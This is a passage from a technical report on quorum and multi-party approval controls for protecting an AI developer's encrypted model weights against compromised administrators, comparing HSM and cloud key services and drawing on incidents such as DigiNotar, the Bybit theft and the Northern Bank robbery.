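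The company chooses the quorum when it creates the Security World, and Entrust's command-line tool for replacing the administrator cards cannot change it. After a replacement, the old cards still work with old copies of the recovery data, which may exist on backup tapes and other computers. Entrust advises erasing the old cards immediately. Otherwise, former administrators could keep a working quorum for years.

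nShield also has operator cards, which can require a quorum before the HSM loads a particular encryption key. Unlike Google's quorum, this one can stop a lone person from decrypting. However, it applies to loading the key, so the application can then decrypt repeatedly without new approvals. With an ordinary card set, the HSM removes the key from memory when someone takes out the last card. With a "persistent" set, the key stays loaded after that, until the application disconnects, the power fails or a time limit runs out.

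The quorum on operator cards is often one. Entrust notes that some applications require this, and PKCS #11, the common programming standard for using HSMs, supports only card sets with a quorum of one, although Entrust has extended its own version. Delinea, which sells a system for storing passwords, tells customers who protect it with operator cards to set the quorum to one. nShield HSMs in FIPS Level 3 mode also need a card to authorize most operations, including creating keys. Entrust's *Configuring Allowed Smart Cards for an nShield HSM* recommends leaving an operator card in the slot to meet this requirement, but the card's presence is then not evidence that anyone approved a particular operation.

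Azure Managed HSM requires a quorum only for recovery. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the account that creates the HSM can at first perform any operation on it, and no other account can. Before using the HSM, the customer must activate it by providing three to ten public keys and choosing how many of the matching private keys recovery will require. The HSM then encrypts its recovery material, called the security domain, so that decrypting it requires at least that many of the private keys.

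To recover the HSM after a disaster, the customer creates a new one, which supplies its own encryption key. According to Microsoft, preparing the material for the new HSM then requires the old security domain and at least a quorum of the private keys. The split secret is most exposed during this step, so the company should control which computer is used and who is present.

Microsoft says this quorum is meant to prevent "single-person control over HSM recovery". It does not apply to everyday administration, where a single Administrator can still assign the role that permits decryption. Approvals in Privileged Identity Management would help Northmoor, but they cover a person's access, not each change that person makes.

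### AWS's multi-party approval and key policies

AWS has a more general quorum system, multi-party approval, in which a team must vote for an operation before it happens. If it covered key policies, Northmoor could require approval from B or C before A could change the master key's policy.

AWS's multi-party approval does not appear to cover them. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* describes a "predefined list of operations" in two products. In AWS Backup, a team can approve access to specially protected backups. In Payment Cryptography, a service for banks and payment companies, the protected operations are importing a root certificate, which determines whose keys the service will trust, and attaching or detaching the approval team. The list does not include the key service that Northmoor would use. AWS's *Document history*, which lists significant changes to that service's guide, has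 entries up to March 2026, and none adds multi-party approval.

The Payment Cryptography version shows what such a control could look like. AWS (2026) says that two or more people must approve the import, even if the requester already has the necessary permissions, and that the import does not go ahead if the team refuses or the time runs out. The requester must also include a comment explaining the request.

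AWS Multi-party approval also protects the approval team from its own administrator. Changes to a team need that team's approval, and a new team becomes active only after every invited member accepts, according to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026).

Until February 2026, an administrator of AWS's identity service, which approvers use to log in, could also get around the quorum requirement by resetting approvers' credentials and voting as them. AWS now emails each approver a six-digit code, which they must enter within ten minutes to complete a vote. AWS (2026) says this stops identity administrators from impersonating approvers. An administrator who also controlled the company's email could presumably read the codes, so a company should give those two jobs to different people.

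### Why companies exempt decryption

Northmoor's inference service has to decrypt the data key whenever it loads the weights on a new machine, such as when a machine fails overnight or demand suddenly rises. If the service loaded the weights 200 times a day and every decryption needed two approvals, Northmoor's administrators would have to give 400 a day. They would probably soon stop reading the requests, and customers would have to wait whenever nobody was available to approve a request.

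Vendors acknowledge that these controls don't suit every operation. Thales calls it "impractical" for most applications to need a physical key every time they access the HSM. AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that must happen without delay. Entrust offers "module-protected" keys, which need no card or passphrase, for web servers that have to recover immediately after a restart.

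Luna's compromise is activation, in which a quorum presents its USB keys once and the HSM caches the role's secret. Applications can then log in with a password until the HSM restarts or loses power, after which the quorum must present its keys again. An optional setting restores activation automatically after an outage of up to two hours. The partition's Security Officer decides whether to allow activation, but must always log in with the physical keys.

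Activation can apply to the Crypto Officer role, which manages keys, as well as to the Crypto User role, which can only use them. An AI developer should activate only the Crypto User for its inference service, because activating the Crypto Officer would let anyone with that role's password manage the keys without a quorum.

nShield's European mode has another compromise. A company can limit how often an application may use an "assigned" key after each authorization, up to 9,999 times, and for how long. At 200 decryptions a day, the highest limit would last about 50 days. A thief with access to the inference service could still use one of the 9,999, so the limit mainly restricts how long an old authorization remains useful.

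A company can exempt its inference service from quorum approval without exempting everyone else. The HSM maker Securosys lets customers attach a policy to each key, with separate rules for using the key, changing the policy, and blocking or unblocking it. Each rule can name several groups of approvers, with a quorum for each group and a waiting period. One example in Securosys' *Authorization Policy* requires one of seven board members and three of six security officers to approve a decryption.

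Approvers in this system are public keys, so one could belong to a program. Northmoor could let the inference service approve its own decryptions, require three of its five administrators to approve anyone else's, and require the same quorum and a day's wait to change the policy. An empty rule imposes no conditions. When creating a key, the customer has to decide whether it will have such a policy, because nobody can add one later.

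Requiring a quorum for decryption makes more sense for weights that no service is using. Northmoor might encrypt an archived copy of an old model, or a finished but unreleased one, under a separate master key. If it decrypts that file only a few times a year, requiring three people to attend each time would be a small burden.

### Which operations need a quorum

In the table below, "Yes" means the product requires a quorum, "Optional" means the customer can require one, and "No" means one authorized person or program is enough.

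| Operation | Google single-tenant | AWS CloudHSM | Thales Luna | Entrust nShield | Azure Managed HSM | AWS key service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt | No | No | Optional, at login | Optional, when loading the key | No | No |
| Change who may use a key | No | Optional | Optional | Optional | No | No |
| Add a user | No | Optional | Optional | No | No | No |
| Change logging | No | No | Optional | Fixed at creation | No | No |
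| Restore a backup | None listed | No | Optional | Optional | Yes, on a new HSM | None listed |
| Change the quorum | Members: yes. Threshold: fixed | Yes, once set | Optional | Fixed at creation | Unclear | No quorum |

For a Luna HSM, "Optional" means that the operation requires more than one person only if the company has split the secret of the role that performs it. On an nShield HSM, changing who may use a key requires moving it to a new set of operator cards, which needs the administrator cards. Creating a new card set for future keys needs at most one existing card. nShield's audit log is on by default in recent versions, but it records a key's use only if someone enabled this when creating the key.

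## Does a quorum stop one compromised administrator?

The argument that a quorum stops A is that the state service controls nobody else at Northmoor. If every step toward an unseen decryption needs approval from three of the five administrators, A can supply one but has no honest way to get the other two.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the principle behind a quorum "separation of privilege". If a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

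For a master key, the argument has four premises:

1. Every route to decryption needs the quorum, including policy edits, new roles, the inference service's own identity, backups and recovery paths.
2. Every route to silencing the record needs it too.
3. The approvers can see what they are approving.
4. The software that enforces the quorum is sound, and nobody has left the keys unlocked.

Companies usually exempt the inference service from the quorum, so a compromised administrator may still be able to decrypt through it. The audit log matters mainly because it is one of the few protections on that route.

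### The smallest sufficient group

The protection a quorum provides depends on the smallest sufficient group, which is the fewest people whose compromise or cooperation is enough, by any route, to decrypt the weights undetected. With a quorum of three, this group is not necessarily three people, and it can include people who approve nothing, such as a programmer at a supplier.

To calculate it, a company lists every group X that could decrypt the data key and every group Y that could silence the record. The size of the smallest sufficient group is

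g = min |X ∪ Y|

where the minimum is over all pairs of groups. Someone who belongs to both X and Y counts once. If any three of five administrators can change the key policy, and any three of the same five can change the log settings, g is 3. If five other people controlled the log settings, again with a quorum of three, g would be 6.

An adversary who already has the encrypted file can finish before anyone reads the log, and so can do without Y. The number then falls to

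h = min |X|

Controls on logging can raise g but not h. Both numbers are minimums, so a single unguarded route determines the result. If a company has ten routes that each need three people and an eleventh that needs one, its smallest sufficient group is one person.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri give this kind of count a formal basis in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. They define a policy by a list of n permissions and a number k. A system satisfies the policy if no k − 1 users together hold all n permissions. When individuals hold the permissions, g is the largest k for which the system satisfies the policy.

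Their example comes from a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson, which treated separation of duty as one of two main defenses against fraud and error. Clark and Wilson reasoned that a computer usually cannot check facts about the outside world, so a business should have different people carry out different parts of a task. A key service likewise cannot check whether A has a good reason for editing a policy.

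In the example, a purchase has four steps: ordering the goods, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and authorizing payment. The company wants at least three people to take part. Alice can check deliveries and authorize payments. Bob can record invoices, and a second role in quality control also lets him place orders. Neither can complete a purchase alone, but Bob's second role lets the two of them do it without a third person.

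Li and colleagues prove that checking such a policy is coNP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the difficulty grows with k, and k is small here. Northmoor can find out whether one person is enough by looking at each person's permissions once, and whether two of its five administrators are enough by checking ten pairs.

Writing down the permissions correctly is harder. Li and colleagues assume that having one permission never implies having another, but in a key service, someone who can manage a key can often give themselves permission to decrypt with it. Before counting, Northmoor must treat each person as already having every permission they could give themselves.

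Permissions also change over time. In another example from the paper, Bob places an order, then loses permission to order and gains permission to pay. He can then pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Northmoor would have the same problem if an administrator gave an account permission to decrypt, moved to the logging team and then used the account.

Companies commonly enforce separation of duty by declaring two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold both. Li and colleagues warn against confusing this rule with the separation of duty it is meant to enforce. The rule doesn't help if a single role contains every permission an adversary needs. A rule that applies only within one session, like the role separation in FIPS 140-3, is weaker still.

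### Whether every route to decryption needs the quorum

Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of the safety question. To find out whether someone could read a file, one must also check whether they can change who has access to it, or change who may make that change. They also wanted systems to check every access, including during setup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A quorum designed for daily work tends not to cover these situations.

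At Northmoor, the quorum would have to cover anyone who could do one of these things alone:

- replace the key policy, attach an IAM policy or create a grant
- create a role that can decrypt, or change who may use an existing one
- release new software for the inference service, or log in to the machines it runs on
- restore a backup of the HSM onto hardware they control
- regain control of the key through a recovery path, such as the provider's support desk

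No single product covers the whole list, so a buyer has to go through it line by line.

The inference service is the hardest item to cover with a quorum. It decrypts without approval, so the quorum has to apply to changes in the service instead. An engineer who can release its software without a second person's approval could add a few lines of code that copy the data key elsewhere, and the log would show only the usual requests. Northmoor's chart of key administrators does not include this engineer.

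Recovery paths exist for days when credentials are missing and few people are available, so a company has good reason to make them easy to use. A stronger quorum on ordinary changes makes these paths more attractive to an adversary. If one person can convince the support desk that they speak for Northmoor, that person can get around the quorum alone, however many approvals it requires.

The account owner poses a similar problem. Saltzer and Schroeder described systems in which whoever controls access at one level can grant themselves access to everything below it. They thought this matched how many organizations work, but objected that nothing checked the use of the higher authority. A savings bank manager, by contrast, might authorize a withdrawal for a customer who has lost their passbook, but only after advertising the loss in a newspaper.

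In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder suggested attaching a rule, which they called a prescript, to each access list. When someone changes the list, the rule could log that person's name, delay the change by a day, hold it until a second person attempts the same change, or hold it until a particular person gives a signal. They wrote that the idea was not very well developed in existing or proposed systems. Cloud services now routinely log such changes, but a default key policy doesn't impose a delay or require a second person.

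### Whether every route to silencing the record needs it

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued digital certificates, which web browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into its network and issued false certificates. Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated for DigiNotar and the government, published its findings in *Black Tulip* (2012).

DigiNotar required two people to check a certificate request before a third step sent it for signing. Staff could enter the room that held the servers and the HSM only with a hand scan and a PIN, after passing through other locked doors. The logs had much weaker protection because the logging service ran on the same eight servers that issued the certificates, and the intruder gained full administrative rights on them.

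At 2:13 a.m. on July 2, somebody, presumably the intruder, switched off the logging service on a server that issued certificates for the Dutch government, and switched it on again eight hours later. Another server's log has a gap of about six and a half hours, starting on the night after the first false certificates were issued. The software signed its log files so that staff could detect tampering. Two files failed the check, but the file with the eight-hour gap passed, because a signature protects the entries in a file and cannot show what would have been recorded while logging was off.

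Fox-IT found other evidence in files the intruder had deleted. Four servers had used 236 serial numbers that matched no certificate on record. One belonged to a false certificate for Google's websites, and some of the others may have been the result of software errors. The investigators concluded that a suspicious log entry was weak evidence and that the absence of one was no evidence. DigiNotar therefore could not tell which certificates were genuine, and it went bankrupt that September.

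Access logs from the main web server were missing for the period up to July 11, and DigiNotar thought one of its own administrators had deleted them because the disk was full. A rule requiring two people to approve changes to log settings might not have covered someone deleting logs to free disk space.

A quorum on the log settings is less necessary at Northmoor because nobody who manages keys can delete entries from the log store. It is still useful for the settings that control what reaches the store.

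The value of a reliable record depends on what a company can do with it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared such records to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet, which a thief can open only by damaging it. They thought this might suffice for a tactical plan, which an army can replace once it knows the enemy has read it. DigiNotar could revoke a false certificate. Northmoor cannot revoke a copy of its weights, so a record helps only if the company receives it before the data key is released.

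### Whether approvers can see what they approve

On February 21, 2025, hackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest theft of its kind at the time. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that the FBI attributed the theft to a unit of North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. Bybit kept the money in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger. The program released funds only if at least three authorized people signed, and it received the required signatures that day.

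Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed how the signers came to approve the theft. Together with the account from Wilson Center, the sequence is as follows:

1. The hackers compromised the computer of one developer at Safe{Wallet}, a supplier whose web page Bybit's staff used to prepare and sign transfers.
2. They stole the tokens that kept the developer logged in to the supplier's AWS account. This got them past multi-factor authentication. They worked during the developer's normal hours so that nobody would notice.
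3. They altered the web page's software. It behaved normally for other customers. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer, it sent a different operation to that person's signing device.
4. After the person signed, the software put the original details back, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
5. Once they had enough signatures, the hackers submitted the hidden operation themselves. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one of their own, and they emptied the wallet.

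Sygnia, a security firm, traced the altered software to the supplier's developer and found that its makers had designed it for Bybit's signers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The supplier's preliminary report also traced it to a developer's laptop, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reported that the hackers had removed the altered software from the supplier's storage within two minutes of the theft, but copies remained in browser caches.

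One person was enough to steal from this wallet, although theft was supposed to require three. That person worked for a supplier and could not sign anything.

People disagree about how much the signers were to blame. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that they signed without verifying the full details on their hardware devices. Rivas and colleagues agree that a careful check could have prevented the theft, but their reconstruction makes the mistake understandable. Both versions of the request contained long, unreadable strings of characters. The most telling difference was one field that had the value 1 instead of 0, and Bybit had knowingly approved an operation with that value the month before. A control that depends on people noticing such a digit every time will eventually fail.

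Northmoor's approvers would face an easier version of this task because they can at least read a key policy. But AWS replaces the whole policy at each edit, so A could submit a long new policy that removes a former employee, as promised, and also adds an account whose name resembles that of the inference service. If B and C read only A's description of the change, they would approve it in good faith.

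The Wilson Center suggests that Bybit could have simulated the transaction before signing it. That would help only if the simulation used the data that had reached the signing device. In October 2024, hackers stole about $50 million from another cryptocurrency business, Radiant Capital, by showing its developers correct details on their screens while sending false ones to their signing devices. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that neither reading the screen nor running simulations could reveal the deception. Bybit's loss four months later followed much the same pattern, except that the hackers altered the supplier's page, whereas at Radiant they had compromised several developers' own devices. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) covers the Radiant theft in its own annex.

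A better remedy is to narrow what approvers can approve. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed a wallet that could only transfer funds, but used one that could do far more. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules before it goes ahead. Northmoor could accept policy changes only through a short form and have a program reject any change that would let a human identity decrypt. B and C would then have less to read, and A could not hide a new decryption right in a long document. Whoever maintains the program would need the same supervision as A.

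The prescript that waits for a second person to attempt the same change is also stronger than ordinary approval. B would enter the change independently, and the system would act only if B's version matched A's. The extra effort also makes it harder to approve out of habit. This check would have failed at Bybit if all the signers had entered the transfer on the same altered page, so B would need to use different software from A.

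### Unlocked keys

The DigiNotar intruder controlled the servers that sent signing requests, so the intruder did not need to extract a key from the HSM and never did. An authorized employee activated each key by inserting a smartcard into the HSM and typing a PIN. After that, the certificate software automatically signed every request it received. The two-person check took place earlier, in a database and at a workstation in a separate room, and the HSM could not detect or refuse a request that had skipped the check.

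Fox-IT pointed out that control of a server was not enough, because the intruder could issue certificates only while the matching key was active. DigiNotar had no records of when anybody had used the smartcards, so the investigators inferred when keys had been active from the lists of revoked certificates, which the software signed at regular intervals. Logs showed that six of the eight servers had generated these lists automatically, so keys on those servers must have been active. The intruder issued 198 false certificates from one server in four hours on the evening of July 10, and the investigators identified 531 in all.

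DigiNotar said that the smartcard for one server, which issued certificates for card payments in shops, stayed in a vault throughout the break-in. The intruder compromised that server too, but its log shows no activity during those weeks. The log is not reliable evidence, for the reasons above. Still, if the card was in the vault and the key was inactive, the intruder could not have used the key.

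An AI developer that activates a key for its inference service deliberately takes the same risk. It can limit the damage by using separate keys for archived weights and by having the HSM itself check approvals for every requester other than the inference service. It should also record each activation, which DigiNotar did not do.

Discovering the intrusion quickly made little difference at DigiNotar. The company noticed it on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but missed one for Google. Others used that certificate until late August to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar could still revoke the certificate after this misuse.

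### Flaws in the software that enforces the quorum

If an HSM counts approvals in software, a programming mistake could let a request through with too few of them. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws, and that tests on many systems had all found ways in. They added that normal use doesn't reveal such flaws, because people who follow the rules never try what is forbidden. An HSM that has handled every legitimate change correctly for years may therefore still accept a request with too few approvals.

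An HSM is much smaller than those systems, and independent laboratories test it, so serious flaws should be rarer. But A is better placed than an outsider to exploit one, because A can reach the HSM over the internal network, has a valid login and knows its software version. A flaw that only a logged-in administrator can use may look minor to most customers, who trust their administrators, but at Northmoor it could let A act alone where the quorum requires three people.

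The approval system around the HSM can have flaws too. Rivas and colleagues infer that the service which passed transactions between Bybit's signers accepted signatures that did not match the transaction attached to them. The supplier has since added a check that rejects such mismatches. The program that guarded the wallet verified the signatures correctly, but it also allowed an approved operation to replace the program itself, and one such operation removed the three-person rule.

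HSM software can also be replaced, because vendors need to be able to fix it. Installing new software should therefore require at least as many people as the operations the software protects. But if a quorum takes a week to assemble, a known flaw stays unfixed for that week. Threshold cryptography avoids part of this problem because a flaw in one device exposes only one share of the key, but if all the devices run the same software, they probably have the same flaw.

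An adversary would probably try other routes before using an HSM flaw. The DigiNotar intruder got in through outdated software on a web server, and the Bybit hackers got in through a developer's computer. Neither needed a flaw in a device that held keys. As long as one administrator can edit a key policy alone, a state service has little reason to use a rare HSM flaw on Northmoor.

### Northmoor under four designs

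To compare designs, suppose Northmoor manages its own HSMs behind the key service and keeps a backup of them. Its security team watches for new decryption rights and unusual decryptions, but has no alarm on changes to log settings. The team needs 15 minutes to react. An engineer, F, can act alone to release software for the inference service.

With one administrator role, each of the five administrators can edit the key policy, create roles, restore the backup and change the log settings. A can first exclude the key service's events from the log, then add a decryption right and use it. Northmoor would neither prevent the decryption nor have a useful record of it.

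**Separate key and log roles under one account owner.** A and B manage the keys, C and D manage the logs, and E owns the account and assigns the roles. If A adds a decryption right, the security team receives the log entry. If the adversary still has to copy the file, the team can stop the theft, so A would also need C or D to keep the entry from the team. E, however, can take both roles and act alone. If the adversary already has the file, A is enough, because the adversary will have the data key before anyone reacts. In that case, the separation gives Northmoor a record of what A did but does not prevent it.

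Northmoor could get much of this benefit with less effort by keeping its single role and adding an alarm for changes to log settings. Separating the roles would still be better, because an alarm can fail or reach someone who accepts A's explanation.

**If the quorum covers only HSM management**, three of the five administrators must approve adding an HSM operator, installing HSM software or restoring the backup. This prevents one person from taking the master key away in a backup and using it indefinitely without Northmoor seeing. But each administrator can still edit the key policy and the log settings alone, as in the first design, so administrator A can decrypt the data key by the usual route without the quorum's approval.

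Northmoor keeps the quorum on HSM management and extends it to key policy, role creation, log settings and control over who may use the inference service's role. A can no longer add a decryption right, create an identity that has one or disable logging alone. This prevents the attack even if the adversary copied the file months ago.

| Route | One role | Separate roles | Quorum on HSM management | Quorum on policy, roles and logs |
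|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the key policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Create or take over a role that can decrypt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Restore the HSM backup elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Release altered software for the inference service | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change the log settings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Smallest sufficient group** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| **Gain against A** | None | A record | Prevention for backups only | Prevention |

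The numbers are the fewest people each route needs. The fourth design stops A, but one person is still enough, because F can make the inference service reveal the data key. A state service that learned of the new quorum would do better to recruit F than A. If Northmoor requires a second engineer to approve each software release, the minimum rises to two. It reaches three only if each release needs three people, which a company that updates its software several times a day may not accept.

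The figure of three in the last column also depends on the other premises. If A can disguise a change so that B and C approve it in good faith, the route again requires only one person. The same is true if one employee can switch off the approval system, or if the support desk will restore access for a single convincing caller.

A waiting period could improve the second design without a quorum. Suppose a new decryption right takes effect a day after someone adds it, for everyone except E. The security team then has 24 hours instead of a few seconds to read A's log entry and cancel the change, even if the adversary already has the file. A would need help from C or D to hide the entry, so an attack through the policy edit would require two people. Northmoor would have to plan its own changes a day ahead, or let a quorum waive the wait in an emergency.

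## Coercion, collusion and failures that reach several administrators at once

Requiring a quorum of three stops A as long as the adversary cannot obtain two more approvals. A state service could recruit or threaten A's colleagues one at a time, or find a supplier, computer system or government with power over several of them. An approval counts toward the quorum whether an administrator gives it willingly, gives it under threat, or doesn't know that somebody else is using their laptop to give it.

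### Four kinds of compromised administrator

If a thief steals A's credential, A will probably report any strange login or any approval A never gave. Requiring a physical token for login stops many thieves, but not one whose software is already running on A's laptop when A plugs in the token.

Identity checks don't stop a willing insider, and background checks catch fewer of them than employers tend to think. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected failures from intelligence agencies, banks and nuclear sites, and found that many insiders turned to crime only long after they started the job. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had worked there for many years.

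An administrator under threat also passes every identity check, and a background check may find nothing in their past. Bunn and Sagan conclude that no screening or monitoring can prevent employees from acting to protect their families. A coerced administrator would like the theft to fail, as long as the adversary couldn't trace the failure to them.

A person under a legal order may be unable to report it without committing a crime. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret. In Britain, a law from 2000 lets the authorities demand an encryption key from whoever holds it and, in some cases, forbid that person to tell anyone. These laws differ greatly in their purposes and safeguards, but an administrator who would refuse a bribe could feel bound to obey an order under either.

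If a government serves its order on Northmoor itself, the quorum gives no protection, because management would instruct three administrators to comply. However, the company can challenge the order in court, which a lone employee may not dare to do.

| Control | Stolen credential | Willing insider | Person under threat | Person under legal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical token or fingerprint | Often works | No effect | No effect | No effect |
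| Background check | No effect | Sometimes works | Little effect | May show ties to a foreign government |
| Report from the administrator | Likely once they notice | None | Possible, often too late | May be a crime |
| Alarm that a colleague reads | Works if in time | Works unless A has a good excuse | Same, and A may have to lie | Same, and A may have to lie |
| Quorum | Works | Works | Works | Works |

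The quorum does not depend on what has happened to A, provided that enough of the other administrators are free to refuse.

### The chance of losing three administrators

Let p be the probability that an adversary gains control of a given administrator within a year, and suppose that the five cases at Northmoor are independent, so that losing A makes losing B no more likely. The probability that the adversary controls at least M of N administrators is

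P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = M to k = N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from N. Nobody has good data on p for key administrators, so take 0.02 as an illustration. For at least three of five,

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or about 1 in 13,000. The probability of losing at least one administrator is 0.096, and of losing at least two, 0.0038. On these assumptions a quorum of three looks superb.

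Now add a shared cause, with probability c = 0.002, that gives the adversary all five at once. It might be the supplier of their laptops, or the identity provider, the service that checks their logins. The probability of losing at least three becomes

c + (1 − c) × 0.00008 ≈ 0.0021

which is about 27 times higher. The shared cause is ten times less likely than the loss of any particular administrator, yet it accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk.

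Raising M does almost nothing about this and makes the quorum harder to assemble. The last column below is based on an assumed 0.1 probability that each administrator is unreachable when Northmoor needs an urgent approval.

| Quorum | Adversary has enough people, no shared cause | With the shared cause | Northmoor cannot assemble the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.00001 |
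| 2 of 5 | 0.0038 | 0.0058 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00008 | 0.0021 | 0.009 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0000008 | 0.0020 | 0.08 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.000000003 | 0.0020 | 0.41 |

Moving from three approvals to four reduces the adversary's total chance of success by less than 4%, but makes Northmoor fail to assemble its quorum more than nine times as often. Halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce the adversary's chance by almost half without reducing availability.

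The general rule for breaking up a shared cause is that no single cause should reach more than M − 1 members. Suppose Northmoor buys its laptops from two suppliers, each with the same 0.002 chance of a compromise. One supplier must then serve at least three of the five administrators, which is enough for the quorum, and the total risk rises slightly, to 0.0022. With three suppliers serving two, two and one, no supplier reaches a quorum, and the risk falls to 0.00033. The same rule applies to offices, identity providers and governments.

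Attackers can also reach several employees through one person they all trust. In April 2026, hackers took roughly $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Insurance Journal's *Crypto Crime Escalates With Kidnappings, Cons and Human Coercion* (2026). Drift said the thieves had posed as a trading firm for months, met its staff at conferences and deposited more than $1 million to seem credible. They then compromised staff devices with malware disguised as a wallet application. Separate laptops and home addresses would not have removed this shared risk, because the staff all knew the same supposed customer.

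### An adversary who chooses the next target

The independent model suits accidents better than espionage. A state intelligence service that controls administrator A and learns that it needs two more approvals will try to get them, and A can tell it which colleagues have debts and which travel abroad.

Suppose that once the service has anyone at Northmoor, it tries to win over each of the others and succeeds with probability 0.2. Ignoring the shared cause, the chance that it ends up with at least three of the five is then about 0.019, some 240 times the independent figure. A quorum of four would reduce this to about 0.003. A larger M therefore helps somewhat against an adversary who must win people over individually, though it would not have helped against the laptop supplier.

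Groups of insiders are more common than security planners tend to assume. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey in which most nuclear security experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders together. They also cite a database of insider crimes in which about 10% of cases were conspiracies. In the Northmoor model, which assumes that administrators are compromised independently, only 4% of cases with one compromised administrator involve a second. The database covers guards and warehouse staff more than key administrators, so the two percentages are not really comparable, but it gives little reason to assume independence.

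### Northern Bank, 2004

In December 2004, a gang stole £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast by coercing two of its officials at the same time. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* reported the prosecution's account at a later trial. On a Sunday night, men dressed as police officers got into one official's house, put a gun to his head and tied him and his wife up. They drove her away and told him they would kill her if he disobeyed. Others held the second official's family at his home.

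On Monday both men went to work as usual, carrying phones the gang had given them. Early that evening one of them walked out with a bag of cash, handed it to someone at a bus stop and returned within ten minutes. A van then collected two loads from the bank. The gang left the second family at 10:15 p.m. and ordered the officials not to call the police before 11.

The vault had a form of dual control. Bunn and Sagan write that it opened only if two managers worked together. The Sun Journal that month quoted an expert, O'Connor, as saying there were two sets of combinations, so no one person knew enough. The Irish Times and The Independent describe the two men as keyholders. The accounts leave some doubt about the mechanism, but they agree that the gang needed both men and took both.

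Some of the detail comes from the failed prosecution of the second official, whom police suspected of helping the gang. He denied it, and the court cleared him in 2008. If he had been guilty, the robbery would have involved one willing insider and one coerced one, but dual control would have failed in either case.

Dual control still made the robbery harder. O'Connor estimated that the gang had more than a dozen members, with at least four guarding each family. If there had been a third keyholder, the gang would have had to hold another household, and a neighbor would have been more likely to notice. A state service has enough people for this, however, and may not need to take hostages if an administrator's parents live in its own country.

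The gang also knew its targets. It asked where the panic buttons were and mentioned a lecture on kidnapping that one official had attended the week before. Prosecutors said the plan depended on knowing the keyholders and their rota. Northmoor should therefore treat both its list of quorum members and their duty calendar as sensitive.

### Kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders

Whoever controls the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move the money in minutes, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. Criminals exploit this with "wrench attacks", threatening or hurting the holder instead of attacking the cryptography. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counts 72 verified cases worldwide in 2025, up 75% from 2024. Kidnapping was the main method, and more than 40% of the cases were in Europe.

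The attacks have continued in 2026. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than $30 million in violent thefts in the first half of the year, compared with $58 million in all of 2025, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). CertiK put the 2025 losses at $41 million. Both totals are probably too low, because families often settle ransom demands privately.

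By early 2026, between 25% and 30% of the attacks targeted relatives or acquaintances of the holder, up from almost none in 2021. In France the share was over 40%. Chainalysis thinks a likely cause of the French attacks is a tax official who allegedly sold files containing the names, addresses and holdings of wealthy cryptocurrency owners, which would not have required access to the owners' keys.

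Of the attempts through late June 2026, 26% ended in a payment, compared with 67% in 2024. Chainalysis attributes the fall to a wave of less careful attackers in France, rather than to better defenses. These cases show that threats against key holders are common and often work. They are weaker evidence about quorums, because many of the victims could move the money alone.

### Two-person access at the NSA

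Between August 2012 and May 2013, a contractor in Hawaii took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency responded with 40 security measures, including a rule requiring two people for access to its data centers and machine rooms. Congress later asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check the results, and the inspector general published the findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

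The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined seven of the 40 measures. The NSA had fully carried out two of them, a new model for system administration and a count of its administrators. It had only partly carried out two-person access. The auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the protected rooms at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA had also failed to reduce its number of privileged users or fully install technology to monitor what they did.

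This was three years after one of the most damaging leaks in the NSA's history, and the agency had told Congress in 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy for carrying out the measures and judging whether they were finished. The published report was heavily redacted, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), so the reasons at each site are hard to judge.

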